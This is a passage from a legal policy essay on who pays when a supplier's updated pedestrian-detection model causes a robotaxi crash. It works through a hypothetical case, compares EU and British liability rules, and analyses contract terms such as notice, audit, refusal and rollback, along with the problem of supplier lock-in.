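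Shared duties can also go unmet because each party expects another to act. At the steel plant Leplat studied, each department waited for another to repair a signal. A law that gives several companies a general duty of safety could have the same effect, so each duty has to be specific enough that someone can check whether each company met it.

### A crash after a perception update

Suppose the new quarterly model misses fewer pedestrians overall, but 12 of its 150 negative flips show someone pushing a pram at dusk. The perception company's engineers notice the pattern and leave it out of their summary. The integrator's regression tests include no prams at dusk, so it installs the model. Three weeks later, a car injures a man pushing a pram across the road.

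| Party | How it helped to cause the crash | Is it to blame? | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception company | Trained the model and omitted the pattern from its summary | Probably, because it knew and could have warned the integrator | EU: yes, if the model was defective. Britain: only if the insurer can establish a claim against it |
| Integrator | Approved and installed the model | Only if it should have asked for case-by-case results | EU: yes, as manufacturer, if the car was defective. Britain: only if the insurer can establish a claim against it |
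| Fleet company | Ran the car at dusk | No, because it had no sign of a fault | Britain: its insurer pays the victim first |

The companies might argue that the car was not defective, because the new model missed fewer pedestrians than the old one. The victim could reply that the public is entitled to expect a car to stop for a clearly visible pram, and that the old model would have detected him. The victim's reply is stronger, because missing fewer pedestrians overall doesn't make this failure acceptable.

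In Britain, he would receive his money without winning that argument, but the liability gap could reappear when the insurer tried to recover the cost. If the 1987 Act doesn't cover the downloaded model, the insurer would have to prove that the perception company was negligent. The best evidence is a list in that company's files, and without it the company that knew most might pay nothing.

The crash also requires more than compensation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Here the integrator can stop the harm by returning to the old model, but only the perception company can correct the new one. The perception company could also have prevented the crash most easily, by sending a one-line warning.

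The other customers that use the same model need that warning too. If the integrator's insurer settles quietly, these customers may learn nothing, and their cars will keep failing to detect prams at dusk. The British government may use information it obtains from regulated companies to monitor automated vehicles in general, but it would first have to know what to ask for. Requiring the supplier to tell every customer about a serious known weakness would inform them much faster than a lawsuit would.

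### Can contracts close the difference?

An integrator that is answerable for the whole car could buy the missing knowledge and control through its contracts. Suppose each update has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that causes £20 million in damage, an average loss of £400,000. The perception company could find the fault by reviewing the flips for £100,000, while the integrator would have to spend £1 million on its own tests. If the integrator pays all the damages, it won't spend £1 million to avoid that loss, but it should be willing to pay the perception company up to £400,000 for the review.

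In this simple case, the supplier's bargaining power affects only the price. A strong supplier might charge £350,000 and a weak one £110,000, but either way both companies gain and the review takes place. Making one party answerable can therefore lead to good prevention even when that party can't do the work itself.

The bargain is less reliable in practice. The integrator may not be able to tell a careful review from a quick one. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to £2 million, the supplier's average loss is only £40,000, so it has little financial reason to do a £100,000 review well. Keeping its weaknesses secret might also be worth more than £400,000 to the supplier. An integrator with only £4 million to lose has an average loss of £80,000, so it may not buy the review even at its £100,000 cost unless its insurer insists. This is a good reason for the British requirement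 of financial soundness.

Four contract terms would have helped with the pram fault, but a supplier with more bargaining power could weaken each of them.

| Term | What it would have done | How a strong supplier could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Revealed the flips before installation | Promise only a summary of "material" changes |
| Audit | Let the integrator or an independent expert check the results | Charge heavily, or exclude the case-by-case results |
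| Refusal | Kept the old model in the cars during further tests | End support for the old model after a month |
| Rollback | Restored the old model after the first crash | Let the licence for the old model expire |

Notice matters most, because the other terms only help if somebody suspects a fault. The integrator in this example could have refused the update but found no reason to in the summary. The notice should also cover changes by the supplier's own suppliers, such as a new source of training images.

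Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues describe how a customer can become locked in to a supplier by building a product around one model's peculiarities. The robotaxi integrator has adjusted its braking threshold, its precautions and its safety case to one company's model. Changing supplier would mean repeating much of that work, and the perception company knows this at renewal. A large carmaker could threaten to leave or develop its own model, but an integrator with 1,000 cars probably couldn't, so it may have to accept unfavorable terms and still answer for the result.

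Standard contracts would help only a little. Under Article 25, the EU's AI Office may publish model terms, but they would be voluntary, and a supplier that can dictate its own terms has no need to accept them. A legal minimum would be more effective. The British government could make notice, refusal and rollback rights a condition of authorisation, since it has broad powers to set requirements for the authorised entity. Every integrator in Britain would then have to insist on the same terms, and a supplier could not avoid them by choosing a customer willing to accept less. The supplier could still leave the British market, which is a real risk if only one or two companies make a suitable model.

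Contracts can therefore close most of the gap for an integrator with other options, but not for one that depends on a dominant supplier. In the second case, the law should keep one company answerable to victims but also require the supplier to disclose changes and known serious weaknesses to every customer, and to keep the previous version available for a fixed time. These duties cover only what the supplier already knows or controls. They would not help with a weakness the supplier had never found, and the integrator would still have to pay for the resulting damage.
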